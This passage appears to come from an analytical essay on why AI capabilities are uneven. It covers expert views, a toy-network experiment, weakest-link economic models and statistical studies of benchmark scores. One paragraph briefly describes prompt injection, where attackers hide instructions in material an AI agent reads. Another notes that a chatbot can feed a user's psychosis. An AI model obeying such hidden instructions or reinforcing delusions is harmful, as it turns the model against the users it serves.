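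A brilliant new employee would struggle just as much on the first day, so this weakness comes partly from the workplace. But the employee would learn the system within weeks. If models could learn permanently on the job, much of this gap might close, which is why the memory problem Mollick raised matters so much.

AI faces a different sort of obstacle where people are trying to make it fail. A company that puts an AI agent on the open web has such opponents, and so does an army, but a chemist who uses AI for research does not. In October 2025, Toner said that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, was already holding back the use of agents. She agreed that models were getting harder to trick. But attackers can improve too, so a better model doesn't necessarily close this gap.

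Physical work is AI's most obvious weak spot, and many definitions of AGI now cover only "cognitive" tasks, often meaning anything a person could do remotely. Toner doubts that the line between cognitive and physical work is so clear. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his own equipment, then builds different ones when they don't quite work. A senior scientist could advise him by video call, which would count as remote work. But the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling such equipment, and she finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience doing the job well.

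### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy also argues more generally that a mind reflects the process that produced it. In *The space of minds*, he writes that evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world full of other animals, while language models are shaped by imitating text, collecting rewards on set problems, and winning approval from users. In his review of 2025, he wrote that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than growing animals. An animal faces many kinds of problem, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution favours all-round ability. Models are under less of this pressure, because failing at a task such as counting letters does not eliminate them.

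In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Karpathy told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in that ability. Developers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet, which Karpathy called a "crappy evolution".

The argument overstates how well-rounded animals are, since people, as Moravec noted, are strong mainly at what long mattered for survival. It also doesn't settle how the shape of AI ability will change. Karpathy told Patel that developers could make the ghosts a bit more like animals over time, and thought they should. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he suggested that ghosts may relate to animals as planes relate to birds. Planes carry people across oceans but are still worse than birds at landing on a branch. The same comparison opens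 a chapter of Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*.

Romero was more pessimistic. He argued in The Algorithmic Bridge that training a model on maths puzzles stretches one point of the star, its skill at those puzzles, without enlarging the core, so the model becomes a savant. His argument holds only if practising one ability does little to improve the others.

### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to express such ideas mathematically. A model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and each training step changes them slightly to reduce the model's errors. One step may improve some abilities a lot and others hardly at all. Shu and Wei write each ability i as a function C(i) of the parameters, and define its share of a step as

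E(i) = |⟨∇C(i), g⟩| / Σ |⟨∇C(j), g⟩|

Here g is the direction and size of the change that training makes, ∇C(i) is the direction that would improve ability i fastest, and the angle brackets measure how well the two line up. The sum runs over all abilities, so the shares add up to 1. W(i), the amount of updating that goes to ability i, is that ability's share multiplied by the length of the step, added up over the whole of training. The W(i) add up to the training budget. Jaggedness is the variance of the gains, or the average squared distance of each ability's improvement from the mean improvement. Unlike the index from Morris and colleagues, it involves no comparison with people.

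The main theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly as the parameters change, that no step makes any ability worse, and that each unit of updating raises an ability by between α and β points, with the same limits for every ability. Shu and Wei conclude that uneven updating leads to uneven gains. The variance of the gains is at least α² times the variance of W(i), the amount of updating ability i receives, minus a correction that is small when the steps are small.

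The theorem fails unless α and β are equal. Suppose a unit of updating adds two points when training works on arithmetic and one point when it works on planning, so α is 1 and β is 2. If training applies one unit to arithmetic and then two to planning, both abilities gain two points. The variance of the gains is zero, but the theorem requires at least 0.25. If α equals β, every unit adds the same gain and the theorem holds, but it is unsurprising that an ability improves more when training gives it more updating.

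A second theorem shows that devoting more of a fixed budget to one ability lowers the minimum gain guaranteed for the others, though their actual gains may not fall. Shu and Wei also allow for "coupling", in which practice at one ability helps or harms another. Strong positive coupling would undermine Romero's savant argument. Developers can also increase a neglected ability's share by adding a training goal for it.

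The model is more useful for thinking about forecasts than as a proof. In the model, AI can become more uneven and still overtake people at every skill. Suppose maths gets 80% of the budget and planning 20%, each unit adds one point, AI starts from zero, and people score 10 on both. With a budget of 10 units, AI scores 8 in maths and 2 in planning, so it is worse than people at both. With 100 units, it scores 80 and 20, so it is better than people at both, although the variance of its scores has risen from 9 to 900.

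Shu and Wei list five testable predictions but report no experiments. One is that an early concentration of updates should predict later unevenness better than the number of parameters does. Another is that making a model bigger while training it towards the same narrow goal should improve it broadly but never remove the unevenness.

### A network small enough to check

A large model's failure is hard to trace to a missing step when nobody knows which steps the task needs. Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by inventing a two-layer game and training small networks to play it.

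Each round of the game has a board with four records, and each record puts a weight in one of five slots. The lower layer adds up the weights in each slot, and the upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total and a 25% chance of a high one. When it is on, these odds swap. The network receives the records and has to predict the odds, so it must estimate the slot 1 total and keep track of the switch.

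Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the prediction alone, with three random starts for each version. He used a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal state, to see which totals he could recover. The probe recovered the total for slot 1 on 97–98% of boards, but the totals for the four slots that the prediction never needed on only 5–10%, down from 24–37% before training. A more flexible probe still recovered those totals about 38% of the time, so training made the information harder to read but did not necessarily remove it. In a version of the game that needed all five totals, the simple probe recovered each on 88–95% of boards.

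The networks' average error was tiny, but they failed badly on some histories that Tsiokos constructed, in which up to eight middling boards followed a high or low one. The worst errors were about 0.25, the error a network would make with the switch the wrong way round. In ordinary play, the chance of eight middling boards in a row is only 1 in 65,536, so failures on the longest histories barely affect the average. In a later set of networks, the misread boards were mostly close to the cutoffs between low, middling and high totals, including 57 of the 58 boards that one network misread.

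Tsiokos also tried to repair the networks by training them to produce the five totals and feeding these into the prediction. The number of misread boards fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. But in the last round of experiments, only one of three networks given perfect totals passed all the tests. The repairs were also fragile. He took a component that computed the totals perfectly and trained it on the prediction alone. After a single step, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 cases right in the three runs. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, it still got at least 1,468 right after one step.

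The experiment shows that a network can have an excellent average and still have strange gaps, even when it trains on a simple, consistent rule. It is very weak evidence about large models because it covers one family of games and very small networks. Also, four of the five totals were useless for the original prediction, while a model that learns from human text probably gets some use out of almost any skill. Tsiokos leaves larger systems for others to test. His results don't clearly favour either forecast, because all five totals became readable in the game that needed them, but further training quickly spoiled a perfect component.

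### Whether the unevenness will last

Some people expect the unevenness to fade because general training may fill the gaps, if abilities have enough in common that improving some improves the rest. Labs can also target particular weaknesses. Karpathy said in April 2026 that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent. For writing, he imagined a council of language models acting as judges. He complained that AI-written code was often bloated and ugly, but guessed that this was because training didn't reward elegance, and saw nothing fundamental preventing improvement.

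The most ambitious reason for expecting jaggedness to go away is that AI will take over AI research and fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner considers this a typical example of that expectation, along with the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do everything a remote employee does without the company having to change anything. She disagrees with these views but accepts that they might be right.

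Automated research could in principle deal with every cause on her list. But an AI doing this research would need to tell whether a fix had worked, and many abilities are weak because nobody can score them quickly. The AI would have to invent better ways of scoring them, or a way of learning that needs less practice. People learn to run events and manage grants without thousands of scored attempts, so such a way of learning must be possible, but we can't infer from this how soon anyone will find it.

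The case for lasting unevenness is strongest where the outside world slows progress. More computing power can't shorten the wait for the results of a ten-year business strategy, and attackers will keep looking for new methods of attack. Both are reasons to expect some abilities to lag, perhaps for a long time, but neither sets a permanent limit on any ability.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things. She adds that lasting jaggedness is also compatible with severe disruption in the short run. To explain why the transition matters as well as the endpoint, she showed a simulation of a fluid between a hot plate and a cold one. The temperature will obviously even out in the end, she said, but on the way there the fluid forms swirls and intense hot and cold spots, and a molecule in the fluid experiences those swirls. She contrasts this turbulence with the "smooth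 asymptotes" (the levels that curves eventually approach) that many people in AI think about.

Toner argues that if AI progress is uneven, people who want to use AI for safety research or for defence against biological attacks should work hard on these uses now, so that the abilities they need don't lag behind. If AI improved evenly, they could wait until it was good enough.

The best test of general training would be an ability that nobody trained for. If tasks with no benchmark, special data or easy score improved about as fast as maths and code, that would be good evidence that the gaps are filling on their own. Testers would need to know what was in the training data, or they could repeat the mistake that Karpathy thinks people made about chess. To test targeted repairs, they could check whether a fix carries over to similar problems. For example, a model trained to recommend driving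 to the car wash should also recommend driving to a nearby garage for new tyres. If automated research is working as hoped, the time between finding a weakness and fixing it should shrink for hard-to-score tasks as well as easy ones.

Evidence for lasting unevenness would come from tasks named in advance, such as Georgetown's grants, the summer camp schedule or hammering a nail. If AI stayed below the human level on these for years while it kept improving at maths, the structural explanations would be much more plausible. Lee's forecast includes dates. If, by the end of 2028, AI has changed law, sales and architecture as it changed programming, he will have been wrong about how much the simulation gap slows such change. If it hasn't, that will support him only weakly, since regulation or cautious employers could cause the same delay.

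## How averages and weakest links lead to different forecasts

Two people can agree on every score in a capability profile and still make different forecasts, because they summarize it differently. Coey distinguishes people who judge AI by its best performance from people who judge it by its worst. AI's best performance keeps improving, so the first group sees fast progress. The second group sees slow progress, because every model up to May 2026, when he wrote, still made basic mistakes on some tasks.

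Which habit makes sense depends on what the AI is for. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many failed attempts came before it, as long as proofs are easy to check. A chatbot, by contrast, can do terrible harm in a single conversation that feeds someone's psychosis. People who want to cause damage may need an AI with only one strong ability. The economist Charles Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system, since breaking one link can break a chain.

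When AI abilities are very uneven, Coey calls judging AI by its worst performance "closer to the opposite of caution", because the worst ability reaches human level only after all the others have, as in Pueyo's blob.

### One slow step

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. AI does 90 hours of the work a hundred times faster and can't help with the other ten. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the job now takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. If a new model then does those ten hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, which is about 53 times faster than at the start.

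The second improvement barely changes the average speed-up, which rises from 90.1 to 91 when each part is weighted by its original hours. If the developers had instead made the strong part another ten times faster, the average would have risen to about 900, but the whole job would have gone only from 9.2 to 9.9 times faster. Improving the strong part alone can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

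The same limit applies in factories. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over soldering cables in a motor factory. It raised output per hour by an estimated 81–99% at that stage but only about 5% for the whole process, because the stage had taken roughly 320 of the 3,197 seconds needed for each motor. Even if the stage had taken no time, the gain for the whole process would have been about 11%.

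### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

In One Useful Thing in December 2025, Mollick applied this reasoning to AI's uneven abilities. Some bottlenecks come from AI's own weaknesses. He thought that models couldn't yet replace doctors because they weren't good enough at reading medical images, or therapists because they were too helpful when they should push back. These judgements were about the models of 2025 and might not hold for better ones.

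Other bottlenecks come from institutions and would remain even if AI had no weaknesses. If AI finds good drug candidates ten times faster, somebody still has to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results. The US Food and Drug Administration also requires people to review each application.

Mollick borrowed the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Mollick expects AI progress to come in jumps because AI companies concentrate on such problems. His example was slide-making. For over a year, models had been able to summarize a book well for slides, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were a little dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw legible words. This let Google's NotebookLM draw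 each slide as a picture in almost any style, though users couldn't yet edit the pictures.

He concluded that people who want to know where AI is going should watch bottlenecks instead of benchmarks. That's good advice but hard to follow, because a bottleneck is much easier to identify after someone has removed it. The companies trying to improve AI-generated slides, for example, had been working on code, and few people would have named picture quality as the obstacle.

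Mollick's other case was Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from studies on a medical question. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reported that a system called otto-SR had reproduced and updated 12 of them in two days, which would traditionally take about 12 work-years. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this figure assumes one year per review. In separate tests, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant articles, while people kept 81.7%, and it extracted data more accurately than they did.

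However, the system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Mollick wrote that this caused less than 1% of the errors, but that an expert still had to deal with such cases. The percentage doesn't measure how much work those cases take. As *The Last Human Gate* (2026) explains, a system can have a high success rate on routine cases and still leave exceptions that take far more work than average. Waiting for one researcher to answer an email could easily take longer than all the screening.

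*AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a more basic objection from Justin Clark of Bond University, who said that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". People still had to design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data and write up the results. A revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* added the bias assessment, with human reviewers checking discrepancies. Writing was still a weak point in June 2026, according to *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reported a test on two topics in liver medicine.

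Comparing two days with 12 work-years implies a speed-up of more than a thousand times. But if the tasks left to people take up even a tenth of the time a review usually takes, a complete review can't be more than ten times faster.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists think the same arithmetic limits whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this equation for total output Y:

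Y = ( Σ α(i) · Y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y(i) is the output of task i, and α(i) is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is extremely large, Y is the weighted average of the task outputs. If σ is close to 0, Y is the output of the weakest task. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks complements, meaning that each is much more useful when there is plenty of the others.

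The 100-hour job shows how much depends on σ. In this example, the strong part has a weight of 0.9 and an output of 100. The weak part has a weight of 0.1 and an output of 1, which the repair raises to 10.

| σ | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large (the average) | 90.1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 26 |
| Close to 0 (the weakest task) | 1 | 10 |

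The row for σ = 0.5 reproduces the speed-up example. Every row uses the same profile, so the forecasts differ only because of σ, which economists can try to estimate.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose average estimate for substitution between machines and labour is 0.3. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on them. The history of automation also supports the weak-link view. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. That calculation relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks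 had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

In the model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The model therefore supports a forecast of a long delay followed by a very large jump, which someone extrapolating from the slow years would miss.

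Coey objected in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that new ideas in this model improve all tasks generically, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottleneck. He also suggested counting AI systems as "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Both changes would shorten the delay. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts at least 30% annual growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the gap to earlier automation. Much of this dispute is therefore about how soon the weakest tasks will improve, which people who believe in weak links can still disagree about.

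### Jobs in which quality multiplies

A weak step can also spoil good work elsewhere. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) works through a process with ten tasks. If every task has a quality of 0.99, output is 90% of the maximum, and if every task has a quality of 0.90, it is 35%. Nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give 46%. If all ten tasks were at the average of those qualities, 0.94, output would be 54%, so the unevenness itself lowers output here.

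Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When AI takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the algebra. If a worker with h hours produces quality a per hour on each of n tasks, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. After AI takes over k tasks at quality θ, output is

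θᵏ · (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a person spends an hour on each of ten tasks and does each at quality 1. AI takes over five of them at quality θ, and the person now spends two hours on each of the others, doubling their quality. Output, the product of the ten qualities, is now θ⁵ · 2⁵, so AI could be half as good as the person at all five of its tasks without reducing output. The example overstates the benefit of automation, because doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality, but it shows how AI can help even when it does its tasks worse than the person would.

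The weakest-link picture also explains why an occupation's average exposure to AI is a poor guide to job losses. While a few tasks still need a person, automating the others can make that person more valuable and raise wages. Once AI can do the last task, the employer can save the whole wage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that how many people keep their jobs depends partly on demand for the work. Lawyers freed from reviewing documents might give better advice and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work left for them and fewer lawyers.

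### Weaknesses that users can't see

All these calculations assume that people know which step is weak. Gans dropped that assumption in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), where an AI knows the right answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and has to guess in between. He compares it to a bridge on pylons, where longer spans are more dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span beneath them averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would trust the bridge based on the 5-metre figure, when they should refuse to cross it.

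If the points of knowledge fall at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. As the AI learns more, all the gaps shrink but remain just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, and the long ones still make up 80% of the distance people walk. But the average span underfoot is now 3.4 metres, short enough for the cautious person to start using the bridge. Until then, improvements don't help someone who can't see the gaps, because that person doesn't use the AI. Someone who can see them benefits much earlier, by using the AI for tasks in the short gaps and avoiding it for tasks in the long ones.

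The comparison depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. People's tasks may instead cluster where training data is dense, since people write a lot about what they often do. Users would then encounter fewer long gaps. A benchmark that sampled users' actual tasks would also give the 6.8 directly, but users couldn't learn from it which answers to distrust.

### Working around the weak step

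The best reply to the weakest-link argument is that people can reorganise work so that AI never does the tasks it is bad at. Coey uses an O-ring model with "scaffolding", meaning whatever it takes to give each task to the better performer. Suppose a person has a quality of 0.9 on two tasks, and an AI has 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other. The person alone produces 0.81 and the AI alone about 0.50, but together they produce 0.89, so the AI is useful long before its worst ability reaches human level.

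This works only if people can separate the tasks cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last result. A data scientist might let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check only the report. If AI did the analysis badly and a person had to take it over, the fetched data would need a separate check. If AI is only slightly worse than a person at the analysis, it can be cheaper to let AI do it anyway. Reorganising a job gains much less when the steps AI does badly are scattered through it.

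Data on AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues found that, among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer steps when the suitable ones were more scattered. They used a language model to order many of the tasks, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Easier handovers would help, and *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that firms may reorganize jobs when AI reduces the context lost between workers, even if it automates no tasks.

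Workers also have to be able to move to the slow step. A single worker can spend the time saved on the first 90 hours on the last ten, but in a company those hours may belong to people with different training. If nobody moves, a hundredfold improvement in the other steps may not raise output at all. In the economic model *GATE* (2025), the bottleneck is weaker when workers move quickly to the tasks that machines can't do.

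If work is reorganised around AI's serious weaknesses, AI can therefore matter a lot before they are fixed, but an essential slow step can still limit the whole job. The 100-hour job is already well organised when it runs nine times faster, and making it more than ten times faster requires speeding up the remaining slow part or finding a way to do without it. NotebookLM did without code for making slides, but a drug company can't skip the patients in a clinical trial.

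## Statistical studies of whether benchmark scores reflect one ability or several

How soon an AI's weakest ability stops holding it back depends partly on whether its abilities improve together. If models that are best at maths are usually best at coding and reading too, a single number can describe most of the progress, and drawing intelligence as a line has some basis. Otherwise, each ability needs its own forecast. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to AI.

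### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904, Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests correlate with each other. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise in perfect step, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Psychologists use the correlations between every pair of tests to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Psychologists call whatever it reflects g, for general intelligence.

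To do the same for AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Suppose there are K benchmarks, each rescaled so that its scores have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the total variance is then

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

If every pair of 12 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 54% of the variance in scores. If the correlation is 0.79, it explains 81%. The first component's share is therefore mostly another measure of the average correlation.

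Unrelated benchmarks can also show some correlation by chance, especially if the table has few models. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis, in which they extract components from many random tables of the same size. They keep a real component only if it is larger than the matching component in at least 95% of the random tables. Many also use factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis but models only the variation that benchmarks share.

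A general factor found in this way is a pattern in the scores that several causes could produce. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Thomson argued in 1916 that no such energy was needed, because tests will correlate if each draws on many small abilities and some of those abilities overlap between tests. Psychologists still disagree about this, and the question is no more settled for AI.

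### One large factor among models

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors behind benchmark scores. Using only 29 models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*). Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Krakauer reports that this factor explained about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought it reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, more than intelligence.

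Recent studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a maths benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

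*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used leaderboard data from 6 July 2026. The study's requirements were met by 421 model configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its size was 9.53, far above the threshold of 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second component's size was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

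These results can't test Mitchell and Karpathy's claim that skills go together in people but not in AI, though they seem to contradict it. The claim was about what people can infer from an AI's skills when they expect it to resemble a person, and the results cover only AI models. Among those models, a score on one benchmark is a very good guide to scores on others, and the first component is larger than it usually is in people. But the percentages for models and people aren't quite comparable, because a benchmark score often averages hundreds of questions, which hides odd failures on single questions and makes the scores less noisy than those of a short mental test.

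### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations led Epoch AI to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It has the form of a model from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b)))

- C(m) is the capability of model m, which is its ECI.
- D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.
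- α(b) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It has no connection with the σ in the economists' equation.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together, using only the benchmark scores. This works because many models have scores on several benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI intends equal steps on the scale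 to be equally impressive, but the benchmark scores alone can't establish that they are.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models well near its difficulty but poorly far above or below it.

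Under this equation, a model with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark, because the slope changes the gap between the two scores but not their order. The ECI therefore gives each model a position on a single line, as in Bostrom's picture, and can't represent a specialist. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their predictions were fairly good on benchmarks with plenty of data, but some errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

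### What the single number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the data behind the ECI and found that the first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. Only one other component might have been more than noise, and it was borderline. It had high weights on benchmarks that test operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

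The analysis suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so developers who improve it get better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers do the work for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. (These were models of 2024 and 2025. By late 2026 Claude was no longer weak at maths, which fits both explanations, since Anthropic may simply have started working on it.)

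Both worlds allow progress on all the benchmarks at once, but the distinction matters for forecasts because in the contingent world that progress continues only while developers keep paying for it. An ability that nobody pays for falls behind. Romero's savant argument depends on something like the contingent world, which a high correlation between benchmarks doesn't rule out.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how many numbers per model they would need to fill in missing benchmark scores. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the possible scores available, then hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them. Two numbers per model worked best. Using a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict the rest with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. This shows a lot of redundancy among the benchmarks,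 although half of the predictions had larger errors. They also point out that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, which a predicted score can't.

Zhu focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval, which is based on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line. He used two tests, both specified before the analysis, to check whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond general test-taking ability.

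For the structural test, he removed the effect of release date and checked whether the four benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because parallel analysis supported only one factor. When he forced the analysis to produce three factors, the work benchmarks did group together, but his rules didn't justify extracting that many.

In the predictive test, he held out one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, so by this test the scores contained more than one dimension.

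The two tests can disagree because, with only 96 rows, a factor must account for a lot of variance to beat random data, while a much smaller pattern can improve predictions. The predictive result also depends on the method. It held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight ordinary benchmarks slightly more, on average, than predictions of paid work, so the result doesn't show that paid work needs a special ability. It suggests that a single number leaves out a little information about performance on all these tasks.

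### How release dates and model sizes inflate the factor

If a school tests children aged five to fifteen on spelling and the long jump, the scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at both, even though practising spelling doesn't improve anyone's jumping. AI data has the same problem. The time-horizon results that Epoch AI uses cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI notes that, for this reason, benchmarks with few results spread over a long period tend to show higher correlations.

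Size has a similar effect. Developers often release a large and a small version of a model together, and the large one usually does better on nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. Krakauer and Zhu subtracted the score predicted from its release date. If the general factor only reflected newer and bigger models being better, these subtractions should have removed it.

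| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models and 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks | Release date | Largest factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 19 tasks | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general factor shrank after adjustment in all three studies but did not disappear. None of the adjustments is perfect. Zhu's drop of 14.9 points has an uncertainty interval from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true drop could be zero or about twice as large. Most leading companies no longer publish the size of their models, so researchers can't adjust for both date and size in the models that matter most. The adjustments may also remove too much, since newer models really are better, and whatever makes them better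 may itself be a general ability.

The percentages also depend on statistical choices. Kearns argues that including model size in the analysis breaks up a dominant factor that mostly stood in for size. With raw scores and no adjustment, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In his preferred version, the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. But that version also rescales the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. When he rescaled the scores without including size, the two largest factors still accounted for 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the largest factor's share to 91.8%.

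Krakauer used release dates to ask whether the general factor is getting weaker. He found that the share of the difference between models that it explains rose and then fell. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as labs stopped following one recipe of larger models and more data. The models' general level didn't fall. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of his 19 models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100.

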